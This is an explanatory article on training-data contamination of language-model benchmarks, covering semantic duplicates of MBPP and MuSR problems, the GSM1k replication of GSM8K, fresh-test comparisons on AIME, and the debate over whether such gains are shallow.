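| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | With duplicates | 62.3% | 77.6% | 100% |
| | Others | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

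On the problems without duplicates, the models trained on semantic duplicates scored 10 to 11 points higher than those trained without them. The result is more convincing for the two Qwen models than for Olmo 3, which showed no such gain after five passes through the data. Part of Olmo 3's later difference arose because the version trained without duplicates fell from 57.4% to 51.0%.

The rate is realistic for MBPP, but Olmo 3's data contained no duplicates of MuSR. Programmers very often write about MBPP tasks, such as sorting a dictionary by value. Taken literally, a rate of 4 in 10,000 texts for each of 257 test problems would mean that about 10% of all training texts duplicate an MBPP problem, unless many texts match several problems. The experiment therefore represents a benchmark of very common tasks, and the effect on a benchmark of less common tasks is probably smaller.

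The gain on problems without duplicates is also a problem for comparing test items with and without matches, which assumes that duplicates don't change the other items' scores. Across both halves of MuSR, Qwen3.5 scored 76.2% with semantic duplicates and 62.8% without, so the true inflation was 13.4 points. Someone who had only the contaminated model would subtract its score on the other problems, 74.7%, from 76.2% and estimate the inflation at 1.5 points.

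### GSM1k, a new version of GSM8K

Another approach is to write new problems and see whether models do worse on them than on the original ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. The data company Scale AI paid people to write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems of the same kind, without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to write a new one that took a given number of steps to solve. Other people then solved the problems independently, and the researchers dropped any problem whose answers differed.

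The GSM1k problems had to be as hard as those in GSM8K, because otherwise a lower score could simply reflect harder problems. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 problems from GSM8K or 4.4 from GSM1k, so the new set may be slightly easier. A third check used two models trained only on data from before 2021, the year GSM8K came out, and found little difference between their scores on the two sets. But one of them, GPT-2, solved under 1% of either set, which is too few to show much difference.

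Zhang and colleagues tested more than 60 models. The table shows some of the largest gaps and several models with little or no gap.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 91.4% | 90.0% | 1.4 |
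| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 |

Chance typically moves the difference by one to two points. The largest gaps are well above that, and in some model families, including Phi and Mistral, almost every version scored lower on GSM1k. But even Phi-2 solved half of the new problems, so it wasn't just reproducing memorized answers.

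The strongest models had almost no gap. Their developers may have filtered the data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model.

To check whether the models with larger gaps had memorised GSM8K, Zhang and colleagues also measured the probability that each model assigned to the exact text of the test problems. This probability correlated only moderately with the size of the gap (rank correlation 0.36). Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but assigned the text a fairly low probability. Llemma, whose public training data contains a few GSM8K problems, assigned it a high probability but had almost no gap. Zhang and colleagues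 suggest that some developers may have collected training data similar to GSM8K, or chosen which version of a model to release by its GSM8K score. Paraphrases and replicas could also produce a gap without making the exact wording more probable.

Later models score near the top of the scale on GSM1k. In Scale AI's *Math* ranking, which the company retired in January 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 96.6% and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 95.7%. People checked the answers by hand, which raised scores that had been low because of formatting. Claude 3 Opus, for example, went from 82.4% to 95.2%. The page has no matching GSM8K scores, but a model with 96.6% on GSM1k can score at most 3.4 points higher on GSM8K. Problems this easy can therefore reveal very little about inflation in current models.

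### What a fresh test can detect

Unlike a filter, a fresh test doesn't require access to the training data or a rule for what counts as a copy. It can reveal scores inflated by paraphrases, translations, machine-written replicas or a developer's choice of model version, even when the company keeps its data secret. It also measures the effect on the score, whereas a filter only counts matches.

Math contests publish new problems every year. Balunovic and colleagues compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, using human contestants' results to adjust for difficulty. Many models did 10 to 20 points better on the 2024 problems than their 2025 scores would predict, and one, QwQ-32B-Preview, did about 40 points better. The differences were much smaller for HMMT, a less famous contest that training data is less likely to include. Small differences are weak evidence because each contest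 has only 30 problems.

A new test can still underestimate inflation if it resembles the old one too closely. GSM1k's writers worked from GSM8K examples, as AQuA's crowdworkers worked from seeds. The GSM1k writers were told not to paraphrase, but some may have reused a template. The MuSR results suggest that the problem goes beyond reused templates. Models improved almost as much on problems without duplicates as on those with them, so a new set of MuSR mysteries would probably show only a small gap. Similarly, GPT-4o scored equally on GSM8K and GSM1k, so it can solve new problems of that kind, but it may have learned to do so from close copies of GSM8K.

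### The dispute over shallow generalisation

Spiesberger and colleagues argue that some recent progress on benchmarks is shallow. As training collections grow, they contain more texts that work like extra test problems, and scores rise even if models do not get better at unfamiliar tasks. The researchers claim only that benchmark scores mix this kind of improvement with gains on unfamiliar tasks, not that the progress is an illusion.

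The main objection to removing near-duplicates is that developers may legitimately want training to cover every common task. A programmer who needs a function to sort a dictionary by value benefits from Olmo 3 having trained on many such functions. Most of these probably did not leak from MBPP, since thousands of people write the same simple functions independently. Removing them all to get a cleaner test would make the model worse at ordinary work.

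Spiesberger and colleagues want this departure from the usual statistical assumptions stated openly. They also reply that filling the gaps between known examples, even perfectly, may not be the same in practice as solving new kinds of problem. Their experiments don't test this directly, and they used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading ones.

As with repeated search queries, the score's usefulness depends largely on how people use it. It can be a fair guide to how well a model writes common functions, but it overestimates performance on tasks that few people have written about.

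Evidence on whether gains from duplicates carry over to other tasks could help settle the matter. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting, alongside each main benchmark, a control benchmark from the same field on which the model already scores well above chance. By that standard, the gain from MBPP duplicates was not purely shallow, because the HumanEval score rose too. Whether the MuSR gain was shallow will remain unclear until someone repeats the experiment with a control on which the model scores well above chance.
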